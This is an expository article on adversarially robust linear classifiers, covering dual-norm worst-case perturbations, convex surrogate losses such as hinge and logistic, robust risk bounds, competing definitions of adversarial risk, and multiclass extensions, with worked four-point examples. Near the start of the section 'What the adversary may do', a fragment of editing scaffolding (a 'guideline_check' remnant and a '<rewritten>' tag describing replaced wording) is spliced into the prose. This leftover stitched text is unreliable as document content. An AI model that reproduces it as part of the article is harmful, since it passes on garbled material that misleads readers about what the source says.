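# Convex surrogates and risk bounds for adversarially robust linear classifiers

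## Adversarial risk and the exact worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier uses a weighted sum to assign an input to one of two classes. The input is a vector x of d numbers, the label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier is a vector w of d weights. The score w·x is the sum of each input number times its weight, and the classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both produce classifiers of this form but fit the weights to examples differently. Such models are still common where features far outnumber observations. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of genetics and computational biology, where analysts often prefer simple methods that keep the weights small.

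A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still misclassify inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Researchers on spam filtering studied this problem early. Christian Szegedy and colleagues later named such altered inputs "adversarial examples", as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*.

A short formula gives the exact small change to an input that most damages a linear classifier's prediction, whereas finding that change for a neural network is a hard search problem. Choosing weights that leave few inputs open to attack is still hard for a linear classifier, so practitioners usually minimise a convex function instead and can prove that they have found its minimum. Whether the resulting weights leave few inputs open to attack depends on the data.

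### What the adversary may do

The margin of a labelled point is y(w·x), the score times the label. It is positive when the classifier is right. The 0-1 loss equals 1 when the margin is zero or less and 0 otherwise, so its average over a dataset is the error rate. (Authors differ over a score of exactly zero, which some read as a prediction of +1 and others as −1. Counting it as an error for both labels is the cautious choice.)

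text's source material, and I replaced it with a full stop.
- Plain language: "well-informed" replaces "generous to the attacker", and "cannot change" replaces "out of reach".
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The adversary acts after training, on the inputs that the finished classifier receives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The usual mathematical model assumes a well-informed attacker. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), for instance, the adversary knows both the classifier and the label of every point. The adversary may replace x by x + δ, with a different δ for each point, but cannot change the weights or the labels.

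The adversary can choose any perturbation δ whose size ‖δ‖, measured in the attack norm, is at most the perturbation radius ε. The two most common attack norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ adversary may shift every coordinate by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes the norm and the radius in the definition of an adversarial example, and adds that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

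Robust error, also called adversarial 0-1 risk, is the share of points for which some allowed δ brings the margin to zero or below. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, robust error is never smaller than ordinary error.

### How far a perturbation can lower the margin

Taken literally, the definition asks for a search over infinitely many perturbations at every point. Linearity removes the search. After the attack the margin is

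y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

The adversary cannot change the first term, and the second does not depend on x, so the adversary only has to make y(w·δ) as negative as possible. If δ is an allowed perturbation then so is −δ, so the lowest possible value of y(w·δ) is minus the highest possible value of w·δ for either label. The label therefore affects the direction of the best attack but not its strength. Any allowed δ can be written as εu, where u has attack norm at most 1, so the highest value of w·δ is ε times the highest value of w·u over all such u.

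That last quantity depends on w alone, and it has a name. It is the dual norm of w, which Ribeiro and colleagues define, as is standard, by

‖w‖∗ = the maximum of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

Putting the steps together, the smallest margin that the adversary can force, the robust margin, is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗.

The adversary succeeds on a point exactly when y(w·x) ≤ ε‖w‖∗, and robust error is the share of points that satisfy this inequality. The derivation uses no approximation. The worst-case attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖∗ at every point, so this quantity only has to be computed once for the entire dataset.

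The dual norm is easy to work out for the two common attacks. For an ℓ2 attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that w·u is at most ‖w‖₂, with equality when u is the unit vector in the direction of w. The dual norm is therefore also the ℓ2 norm, and the worst perturbation is δ = −εy w/‖w‖₂, a step of length ε directly towards the decision boundary and, if ε is large enough, across it. For an ℓ∞ attack, each coordinate of u can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so w·u is largest when each coordinate equals the sign of the corresponding weight. This maximum is the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm and the worst perturbation is δ = −εy sign(w).

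Dividing the inequality by ‖w‖∗ gives it a geometric meaning. Zhao shows that |w·x|/‖w‖∗ is the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in the attack norm, so the adversary succeeds on a correctly classified point when the boundary lies within ε of it. Doubling all the weights does not change whether the attack succeeds, because it doubles both the margin and the loss of margin. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to their *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, use this to fix the length of w at 1, after which an ℓ2 adversary succeeds exactly when the margin is at most the radius. They also require the altered input to stay inside a ball around the origin. This does not weaken the adversary, because the shortest path to the boundary brings the point nearer to the origin. Other limits on the inputs can weaken it. For example, if pixel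 values must stay between 0 and 1, the perturbation in the formula may lead outside the permitted range, and ε‖w‖∗ is then only an upper limit on the loss of margin.

The ℓ1 norm in the ℓ∞ formula explains why linear models with many inputs are so vulnerable to small perturbations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that if the d weights have average magnitude m, the adversary can move the score by εmd. This grows with the number of inputs, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.25. A change of this size is visible, but the images are nearly black and white, and people can still read them easily.

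### Four points

A dataset of four points in two dimensions illustrates the definitions and is small enough to check by hand. The points (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have label +1, and (−2, 1) has label −1. The classifier has no bias term (a constant added to the score), so its decision boundary passes through the origin. The attack is ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, so the adversary can move each point anywhere within a square of side 1 centred on it.

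The classifier w = (2/3, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 2/3, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5 lowers every margin by 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. The table compares it with w = (3, 4), which has an ℓ1 norm of 7 and an ℓ2 norm of 5. The same ℓ∞ attack lowers the margins of this second classifier by 3.5, and an ℓ2 attack of the same radius lowers them by 2.5.

| Point | Label | Margin, w = (2/3, 0) | Robust margin, ℓ∞ | Margin, w = (3, 4) | Robust margin, ℓ∞ | Robust margin, ℓ2 |
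|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | 4/3 | 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | −2/3 | −1 | −3 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 4/3 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Share at or below zero | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

On clean data, both classifiers misclassify only (−1, 0). Under the ℓ∞ attack, the first classifier's error stays at 1/4, while the second's rises to 3/4. The adversary moves (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), where w = (3, 4) gives a score of −0.5, and moves (−2, 1) to (−1.5, 1.5), where the score is 1.5. The second classifier's larger raw margins do not protect it, because they come from the length of w. The choice of norm also matters, as the last column shows: with the same weights and the same ε, the ℓ2 adversary cannot change the prediction at (1, 0).

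The dataset includes the point (−1, 0) so that no w achieves zero error. Its score is always the opposite of the score at (1, 0), but both points have the label +1, so every linear classifier through the origin fails on at least one of them. The lowest possible robust error for any w is therefore 1/4, and w = (2/3, 0) achieves it.

### Convex functions, subgradients and surrogate losses

The formula gives the robust error of given weights but is little help in finding good ones. On the four points, robust error can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so a small change to w usually leaves it unchanged, and an algorithm that looks for a direction in which the error decreases usually finds none. Even without an adversary, minimising the plain 0-1 loss is NP-hard, as Bao and colleagues note, so nobody expects an algorithm to do it efficiently in every case. Training methods get round this with three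 ideas from convex analysis.

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ tf(a) + (1 − t)f(b) for all a and b and every t between 0 and 1. The graph is shaped like a bowl, possibly with creases or flat stretches, but it has no second hollow where a descent algorithm could get stuck. Every norm is convex, by the triangle inequality.

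A subgradient takes the place of the slope where a convex function has a crease. The vector v is a subgradient of f at a if f(b) ≥ f(a) + v·(b − a) for every b, which means that the linear function on the right touches f at a and never rises above it. For example, a line through the origin stays on or below the V-shaped graph of |t| exactly when its slope is between −1 and 1, so each of these slopes is a subgradient at zero. The set of all subgradients at a point is called the subdifferential, which in this case is the interval from −1 to 1. Away from zero, the only subgradient of |t| is its ordinary slope.

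Subgradients also give the adversary's worst perturbation. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves that, for logistic regression under any attack norm, this perturbation is −εy v/‖v‖, where v is a subgradient of the dual norm at w. (If w is not zero, v already has attack norm 1 and the division changes nothing.) For w = (2/3, 0) and an ℓ∞ attack, the subgradients of the ℓ1 norm are the vectors (1, s) with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1. The adversary must change the first coordinate by the full ε but can change the second by any amount up to ε, because its weight is zero. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this freedom when it analyses a robust support vector machine through its worst-case points. It picks one of the equally damaging perturbations that satisfies the conditions for an optimal solution.

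A surrogate loss is a loss that training minimises in place of the 0-1 loss, and it is called convex if it is convex in the margin. The 0-1 loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is a convex surrogate that is never below the 0-1 loss. It is 0 for margins of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1, reaching 1 at margin 0. Because its slope is nonzero at every margin below 1, a training algorithm can use the slope to reduce the loss there.

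If the loss φ never increases as the margin grows, the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most, so the worst-case loss at a point is φ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗). Ribeiro and colleagues state this for the logistic loss and similar losses. The average of this worst-case loss over the dataset is the robust surrogate risk, which is convex in w whenever φ is convex and non-increasing, because the robust margin is a linear function minus a convex one. The logistic objective printed in Goodfellow and colleagues multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which would make the attack help the classifier on points labelled −1. Code based on that objective needs a sign correction so that the penalty lowers the margin for both labels.

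### What counts as an attack

A practitioner has to decide which changes to an input count as attacks before choosing a surrogate or a radius. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports that no definition of adversarial risk is universally accepted, and attributes incorrect proofs in some theoretical work to the variety of definitions.

The usual definition, which everything above uses, holds the label fixed over the whole ball of radius ε around x, so any prediction other than y anywhere in the ball is an error. Gourdeau and colleagues call this the constant-in-the-ball risk. It is convenient mainly because evaluating it takes only the classifier and the correct label of x. However, the true label may change inside the ball. Their starkest example is a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of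 those bits changes the correct label, so the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 against an adversary who may flip a single bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also notes that once the ball covers the whole space, the classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is one that gives every input the same label.

The four points show this effect. The squares around (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) share one corner, (−1.5, 0.5). Any classifier, linear or otherwise, makes a single prediction there, which is wrong for one of the two points. The rule "+1 when the first coordinate exceeds −1.5, otherwise −1" labels all four points correctly, but its fixed-label robust error is 1/4 even if it gives the true label everywhere.

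One remedy is to compare the prediction at x + δ with the true label at the same point. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this version, called the exact-in-the-ball risk. The true function then has zero risk, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also notes. However, evaluating this risk requires correct labels at unlabelled points.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, instead restrict the adversary using a reference classifier g, which for images could be the human eye. A perturbation δ of size at most ε is adversarial for a classifier f only if f agrees with g at x, g gives x and x + δ the same label, and f gives x + δ a different one. Adversarial risk is the share of points that admit such a perturbation. Points that f already gets wrong don't count, since those are ordinary mistakes. With the rule above as g, the classifier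 w = (3, 4) has an adversarial risk of 1/2, from (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and w = (2/3, 0) has an adversarial risk of zero because its entire robust error is the clean mistake on (−1, 0).

They changed the definition in response to a claim, then gaining ground, that accuracy and robustness are inherently at odds. If two points with opposite labels lie closer together than ε, an accurate classifier has to switch its prediction between them, and the fixed-label definition counts that switch as a failure. Suggala and colleagues argue that the resulting trade-off is an artefact of the definition. They prove that if g is a Bayes optimal classifier (one with the lowest possible ordinary error), then every classifier that minimises ordinary 0-1 risk plus any multiple of their adversarial risk is also Bayes optimal. Under the fixed-label definition, this result also requires some Bayes optimal rule to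 keep its label constant within ε of the data. Without that condition, a large enough weight on the adversarial term always reduces accuracy. They checked this with linear classifiers on 100,000 synthetic samples from two squares, each at distance 1 from the boundary between them, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary error stayed at the optimal 0.3 for ℓ∞ attacks up to ε = 1 and could rise above it for larger ε.

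The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers all classifiers, whereas a practitioner searches a restricted class with limited data. The same paper constructs a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within 0.02 of the optimum but whose adversarial risk, by the new definition, is at least 0.95. This classifier gives a tiny weight to each of many irrelevant coordinates. Their contributions mostly cancel on clean data, but an ℓ∞ adversary can perturb the coordinates so that the contributions add up and change the prediction. The reference classifier ignores those coordinates, so its label stays the same and the attack still counts under the new definition.

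Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, measured how vulnerable a learner remains when attacks must obey a still stricter rule. A target linear classifier with weights w⋆ generates the labels, and the learner fits weights w to n examples in d dimensions. An attack is "consistent" if it flips the learner's prediction without changing the target's score, a stronger condition than keeping the target's label. The perturbation must therefore satisfy w⋆·δ = 0. Subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from w then leaves w·δ unchanged, so the dual-norm argument still holds with ‖w‖∗ replaced by the minimum of ‖w − νw⋆‖∗ over all numbers ν, which is the dual-norm distance from w to the line spanned by w⋆. If the target's score on the four points depends only on the first coordinate, the adversary facing w =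 (3, 4) can change only the second, and the loss of margin drops from 3.5 to 2. The point (1, 0), with margin 3, is now safe, because the attack that defeated it kept its true label but changed the target's score.

With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the error under consistent attacks of radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller radius ρε, where ρ is the ratio of that distance to ‖w‖∗. Better alignment with the target shrinks ρ, but when the target's weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, no estimator aligns perfectly from a finite number of examples per dimension, so some consistent attacks always remain. These attacks can be small. When a typical input has length 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length about 1/√d is enough to flip half of the labels. In the simulations, which use 500 dimensions, that is under 5% of the input's length. More data lowers the error from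 consistent attacks faster than it lowers ordinary robust error. In a second model, where the learner sees features built from hidden variables, adding features, and therefore parameters, reduced the total error under consistent attacks over the range plotted, while the share of points that an attack turned from right to wrong held steady or rose slightly. Both trends reverse in the limit of very many features.

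For a deterministic target, the error from score-preserving attacks is at most the error from label-preserving attacks, which is at most the fixed-label robust error. This ordering does not require Gaussian inputs, although the exact formulas do. The fixed-label robust error can be computed from w, ε and the labelled points alone, whereas the error from score-preserving attacks depends on w⋆, which is unknown when training on real data.

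## Convex functions that bound the risk from above and below

Practitioners need inequalities that relate the robust surrogate risk to robust error and to the surrogate risk on clean data, because the value of a convex surrogate is not an error rate.

### The worst-case loss and its convexity

For a convex loss φ that never increases as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is the loss at the robust margin,

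φ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗).

A bias term b would add yb to the margin and change nothing else, because the adversary cannot alter b.

This is convex in w because the robust margin is a linear function minus a convex one. Mixing two weight vectors u and v into tu + (1 − t)v, with t between 0 and 1, therefore gives a robust margin at least as large as the same mixture of their two robust margins. A larger robust margin cannot raise φ, so

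φ(robust margin of the mixture) ≤ φ(mixture of the robust margins) ≤ mixture of the two losses,

where the last step is the convexity of φ itself. Averaging over the data preserves the inequality, so the robust surrogate risk is convex too.

A shorter proof shows that the worst-case loss is convex in w for every convex φ, even if φ is not non-increasing. For each fixed δ, φ(y w·(x + δ)) is a convex function of w, and the maximum of any family of convex functions is convex. The formula above, however, holds only when φ is non-increasing.

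The squared loss, (1 − y(w·x))², is convex but not monotone. It falls as the margin rises to 1 and then climbs again, so it penalises a classifier for being too confidently right. The adversary can shift the margin by ε‖w‖∗ in either direction and picks whichever leads away from 1. The worst case is

(|1 − y(w·x)| + ε‖w‖∗)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022) prove this in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* for linear regression, where y is any real number and the loss is (y − w·x)². (With labels of ±1, the two losses are equal.) They write e for the error y − w·x and r for the attack's change to the score. The attacked loss expands to e² − 2er + r², which over |r| ≤ ε‖w‖∗ is largest at the endpoint with the opposite sign to e.

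Putting the robust margin into the squared loss can understate the worst-case loss. At the point (2, 1) with w = (2/3, 0), the margin is 4/3 and the attack can move it by 1/3 in either direction. The robust margin is therefore 1, which gives a loss of zero, but the attack can instead raise the margin to 5/3, which gives the true worst-case loss of 4/9. The resulting function is also not convex in w. At the same point, its values for w = (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1) are 0.25, 4 and 6.25, and the middle value exceeds 3.25, the average of the other two.

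Expanding the square also gives lower and upper bounds on the robust squared risk. If R is the clean squared risk, the robust risk equals R + ε²‖w‖∗² plus a cross term, 2ε‖w‖∗ times the average absolute error. The cross term is never negative, and the average absolute error is at most √R, so the robust risk lies between R + ε²‖w‖∗² and (√R + ε‖w‖∗)². As Ribeiro and Schön point out, the robust risk is never more than twice the lower bound. For w = (2/3, 0) on the four points, the robust risk is 1.33, and the bounds are 0.89 and 1.48.

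### Hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential loss

Four non-increasing surrogates are commonly used. Each is convex, nonnegative and equal to 1 at margin zero, so each lies on or above the 0-1 loss. The table shows their average values on the four points, with the squared loss for comparison, for w = (2/3, 0) and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, where the robust error is 0.25.

| Loss | Value at margin m | Value at m = −1 | Clean risk | Robust risk |
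|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 4 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| Logistic, base 2 | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 2.72 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The logistic loss needs the base-2 logarithm to bound the number of errors from above. With the natural logarithm, its value at margin zero is ln 2, about 0.69, so its sum could fall below the number of errors. Dividing by ln 2 fixes this without changing the minimiser. Khim and Loh (2019) also use base 2 in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, but they describe the loss as changing by at most 1 per unit of margin, which is true for the natural logarithm. In base 2, the slope can approach 1/ln 2, about 1.44, in magnitude, and any bound that relies on the slope must include this factor.

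In practice, the losses differ mainly in how much weight they give to badly misclassified points. At a robust margin of −10, the hinge loss is 11 and the base-2 logistic loss is about 14, whereas the squared hinge loss is 121 and the exponential loss is about 22,000. On data like the four points, where some error is unavoidable, the steeper losses let a hopeless point such as (−1, 0) dominate the fit.

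With the exponential loss, the attack multiplies the loss at every point by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖∗), because it lowers each margin m by c = ε‖w‖∗ and e^(−(m − c)) = e^c · e^(−m). Minimising the robust exponential risk is therefore equivalent to minimising ε‖w‖∗ plus the logarithm of the clean risk.

Ribeiro and colleagues require a smooth φ for their classification method, and name the squared hinge as an alternative to the logistic loss. The plain hinge is not smooth, because it is not differentiable at margin 1.

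### Counting robust errors with the hinge loss

Because the hinge loss is at least 1 wherever the robust margin is zero or less, adding it up over n points gives

number of robust errors ≤ n × robust hinge risk.

For w = (2/3, 0), the four robust hinge losses are 0, 2/3, 2 and 0. Their sum is 8/3, so at most two points can be robust errors. The actual number is one. The bound is loose because (1, 0) is still classified correctly under attack but has a loss of 2/3, since its robust margin is below 1, and because (−1, 0) has a loss of 2 but counts as only one error. The base-2 logistic losses sum to 3.58, which allows up to three errors. The sums for the exponential and squared hinge losses exceed 4, the number of points, so they don't rule out any number of errors on this dataset.

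The length of w affects the bound but not the robust error. For weights (a, 0) with a positive, the hinge sum is 4 − 2a up to a = 2/3, 2 + a from there to a = 2, and 1 + 1.5a beyond that, so its minimum in this direction is 8/3. For positive multiples of (3, 4), the sum is never below 4. On robustly separable data, multiplying a separating w by a large enough number brings every robust margin to at least 1, which makes the hinge sum zero. If the sum is below 1, no training point is a robust error.

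A small robust hinge risk guarantees a small robust error, but a large robust hinge risk does not imply a large robust error, because it can result from short weights alone. As w shrinks towards zero, the average of every loss in the table tends to 1, whatever the direction of w. A classifier can also come close to the lowest surrogate risk without coming close to the lowest robust error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves bounds linking these two gaps only where the surrogate is adversarially consistent for the data distribution.

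### How much an attack adds to the logistic risk

A practitioner who already knows the clean logistic risk may want to know how much the adversary adds to it. Convexity answers this from both sides. For this calculation let φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), with the natural logarithm, and let c = ε‖w‖∗ be the loss of margin. The slope of φ is negative, and its size is

s(m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

In logistic regression this is also the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label.

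A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. The tangent at the clean margin m, extended to m − c, gives φ(m − c) ≥ φ(m) + c·s(m). The tangent at the robust margin m − c, extended back to m, gives φ(m) ≥ φ(m − c) − c·s(m − c). Rearranging and averaging over the data,

ε‖w‖∗ × average of s(m) ≤ added risk ≤ ε‖w‖∗ × average of s(m − ε‖w‖∗).

The added risk is at least the reduction in margin, c, times the average probability assigned to the wrong label before the attack, and at most c times that average after the attack. The upper bound is at most e^c times the lower bound, because s(m − c) is never more than e^c times s(m), so the two bounds are close when c is small.

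For w = (2/3, 0) the loss of margin is 1/3, and the bounds hold point by point as well as on average.

| Point | Lower bound | Added loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| (1, 0) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.220 | 0.232 | 0.244 |
| (−2, 1) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.141 |

Suggala and colleagues proved a looser pair of bounds that follows from these. The slope size s is below 1 everywhere, so the added risk is at most ε‖w‖∗. At a misclassified point the clean margin is zero or less, so s is at least 1/2. Dropping every correctly classified point therefore leaves a lower bound of (ε/2)‖w‖∗ times the clean error. (Their objective multiplies the added risk by a weight λ, so both bounds are multiplied by λ too.) On the four points, the looser bounds are 0.042 and 0.333, a range about thirteen times as wide as the tighter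 bounds' range of 0.118 to 0.141.

They describe the upper bound as tight, but the added risk approaches it only when nearly every robust margin is far below zero, which makes the classifier too inaccurate to use. For a good classifier, the upper bound can be very loose. If w has a positive robust margin on every point, scaling w up without limit sends the added risk to zero and the upper bound to infinity. The lower bound is uninformative for any classifier without clean errors, because it is zero however vulnerable the classifier is.

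The same tangent argument works for the hinge loss, whose slope has magnitude 1 below margin 1 and 0 above it. The attack raises the hinge risk by at least ε‖w‖∗ times the share of points with clean margin below 1, and by at most ε‖w‖∗ times the share with robust margin below 1. For w = (2/3, 0) both shares are 1/2, so both bounds equal 1/6, which matches the rise from 0.50 to 0.67 in the table of losses. Khim and Loh derived the upper bound and noted that its penalty is zero once every robust margin reaches 1. Replacing the share in the upper bound by 1 gives the clean hinge risk plus ε‖w‖∗. This regularised objective is the exact worst case for a different adversary, but Khim and Loh observe that it is a loose bound here when a good robust classifier exists.

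These bounds are useful for evaluating a given w but awkward for choosing one, because they need not be convex in w. The crude lower bound includes the clean error, which jumps whenever a point crosses the decision boundary, whereas a convex function that is finite everywhere must be continuous. The tangent-based lower bound is smoother but can still be non-convex. For a single point x = 1 with label +1 and ε = 1, adding this bound to the clean logistic loss gives 0.693, 0.663 and 0.582 at w = 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle value exceeds the average of the outer two, 0.638.

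Khim and Loh's upper bound is hard to minimise for the same reason, since the share of points with positive robust loss depends on w in a complicated way. They suggest trying each possible share from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n. Fixing the share makes the problem convex. They then recompute the bound for each solution using its true share and keep the solution with the smallest bound. This can miss the minimum, because a solution's true share may differ from the assumed share. Minimising the robust hinge risk directly is a single convex problem and gives a tighter bound.

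The lower bounds on robust logistic risk also do not bound robust error from below. On the four points, the clean logistic risk is 0.491, so the robust logistic risk is at least 0.491 + 0.118 = 0.609, yet the robust error is 0.25. With the logarithm in base 2, the logistic loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a lower bound on the robust logistic risk can exceed the robust error.

These bounds also concern one w at a time. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) instead studies how low the adversarial risk of models trained with cross-entropy and other losses can go. It obtains sharper limits for cross-entropy than earlier work, which covered only the 0-1 loss.

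### A ramp between two robust errors

Bounding robust error from both above and below requires a bounded loss. The ramp loss of width ρ is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there. It is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m/ρ) capped at 1, where m is the margin. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use the fact that the ramp loss lies between the step function that is 1 for margins of zero or less and the step function that is 1 for margins below ρ.

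Now apply the ramp to the robust margin. The condition y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ≤ ρ rearranges to y(w·x) ≤ (ε + ρ/‖w‖∗)‖w‖∗, which is the condition for a successful attack at a larger radius. So for any nonzero w,

robust error at ε ≤ average ramp loss ≤ robust error at ε + ρ/‖w‖∗.

With w = (2/3, 0), ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1/2, the extra radius is 0.75. The point (1, 0) has a robust margin of 1/3 and a ramp loss of 1/3, (−1, 0) has a ramp loss of 1, and the other two points have a ramp loss of 0. The average ramp loss is 1/3, which lies between the robust error of 1/4 at radius 0.5 and the robust error of 1/2 at radius 1.25.

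The ramp's width ρ matters only relative to the dual norm ‖w‖∗. A margin of 1/2 is harder to reach when ‖w‖∗ is small, so ρ is hard to interpret without that norm. For a linear classifier, one can compute both the upper and lower bounds directly on the training data. Shrinking ρ brings these bounds closer together but makes the ramp steeper. Yin and colleagues use the ramp because its value changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of margin, and their bounds for new data depend on that limit.

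The cap removes part of the hinge loss's overcounting. With ρ = 1, the ramp losses on the four points add up to 5/3 instead of 8/3, because the loss at (−1, 0) falls from 2 to 1. The cap also makes the loss nonconvex. The ramp is flat where the robust margin is negative, so points there contribute no gradient to a descent algorithm.

### More than two classes

With K classes the classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x. Let y now stand for the index of the correct class. An attack succeeds if it brings the score of some rival class j up to the correct class's score. The margin against that rival is (w_y − w_j)·x, which is the margin of a binary classifier with weights w_y − w_j. The binary argument therefore applies to each rival separately, and the smallest margin that the adversary can force against class j is

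(w_y − w_j)·x − ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗.

A point is a robust error exactly when its robust margin against at least one rival class is zero or less. Yin and colleagues use the formula for ℓ∞ attacks, where the dual norm is ℓ1. The attack reduces the margin by an amount that depends on the pair of classes, so, unlike in the binary case, no single number describes its effect across the dataset. The ramp still applies to the smallest robust margin, but the extra radius ρ/‖w_y − w_j‖∗ also depends on the rival.

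The multiclass hinge loss takes the worst rival: it is the larger of zero and the greatest value of 1 − (w_y − w_j)·x over all j ≠ y. Its robust form stays exact. The adversary wants to maximise over δ a quantity that is already a maximum over rivals, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference. Taking the maximum over δ first, inside each term, gives

max{0, max over j ≠ y of [1 − (w_y − w_j)·x + ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗]}.

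Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, derive this form and note that it is convex in the weights. They use it beyond purely linear models, training neural networks whose last layer is linear and letting the adversary perturb the features that enter that layer. An earlier method approximated the worst perturbation with one step of gradient ascent. For two classes, the closed form gives the worst-case loss exactly, without a search. However, the guarantee covers changes to the features, and a small change to the original image can cause a large change in them.

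Softmax cross-entropy, the usual multiclass version of the logistic loss, has no such closed form. It can be written as

ln Σ_k exp((w_k − w_y)·x),

where the sum runs over all classes, including y itself, whose term is 1. Every rival contributes to this sum. The adversary has only one δ to spend, and the perturbation that helps one rival most may hold another back. Letting each term have its own best perturbation can only increase the total, so the worst-case loss is at most

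ln Σ_k exp((w_k − w_y)·x + ε‖w_k − w_y‖∗).

This bound is convex in the weights because each exponent is convex and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and increasing in every exponent. With two classes, only one term depends on δ, so the bound equals the robust logistic loss.

Shen and colleagues reach the same bound by a longer route that reveals where the slack comes from. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with exponents r_k, equals the maximum of Σ p_k r_k + H(p) over all probability vectors p, where H is the entropy. Using this identity they write the exact worst-case loss as the maximum over p of

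Σ p_k (w_k − w_y)·x + H(p) + ε‖Σ p_k (w_k − w_y)‖∗.

The last term is the dual norm of an average of difference vectors. The average of their dual norms is never smaller, so substituting it and then applying the identity in reverse gives the convex bound. The bound is therefore loosest when the rivals' difference vectors point in different directions and partly cancel.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a three-class example in which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy does not cause an error, although another perturbation of the same length does. The scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the attack is ℓ2 with radius 0.8. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the prediction does not change.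 A perturbation of the same length in the direction (−1, 1) lowers the first score to 0.43 and raises the second to 0.57, so the classifier predicts the second class.

The pairwise formula detects this, since the margin against either rival is 1 and the perturbation can reduce it by 0.8 × √2, about 1.13. Measuring robust error by attacking the cross-entropy would count this point as safe, even with a perfect optimiser. The worst-case cross-entropy is still a valid upper bound on robust error when it is in base 2, because any perturbation that raises a rival's score to at least that of the true class gives a loss of at least 1. In natural logarithms, the worst-case cross-entropy at this point is 0.970, compared with 0.551 on the clean input and 1.188 for the convex bound.

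### Khim and Loh's function transformation

All these formulas move the adversary from the loss into the score. Khim and Loh turn that step into a general definition. Given a scoring function f with labels of ±1, they define a transformed function Ψf whose value at (x, y) is the score after the worst attack: the lowest score within reach when y = +1, and the highest when y = −1. For any loss that never increases with the margin,

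worst-case loss of f at (x, y) = ordinary loss of Ψf at (x, y).

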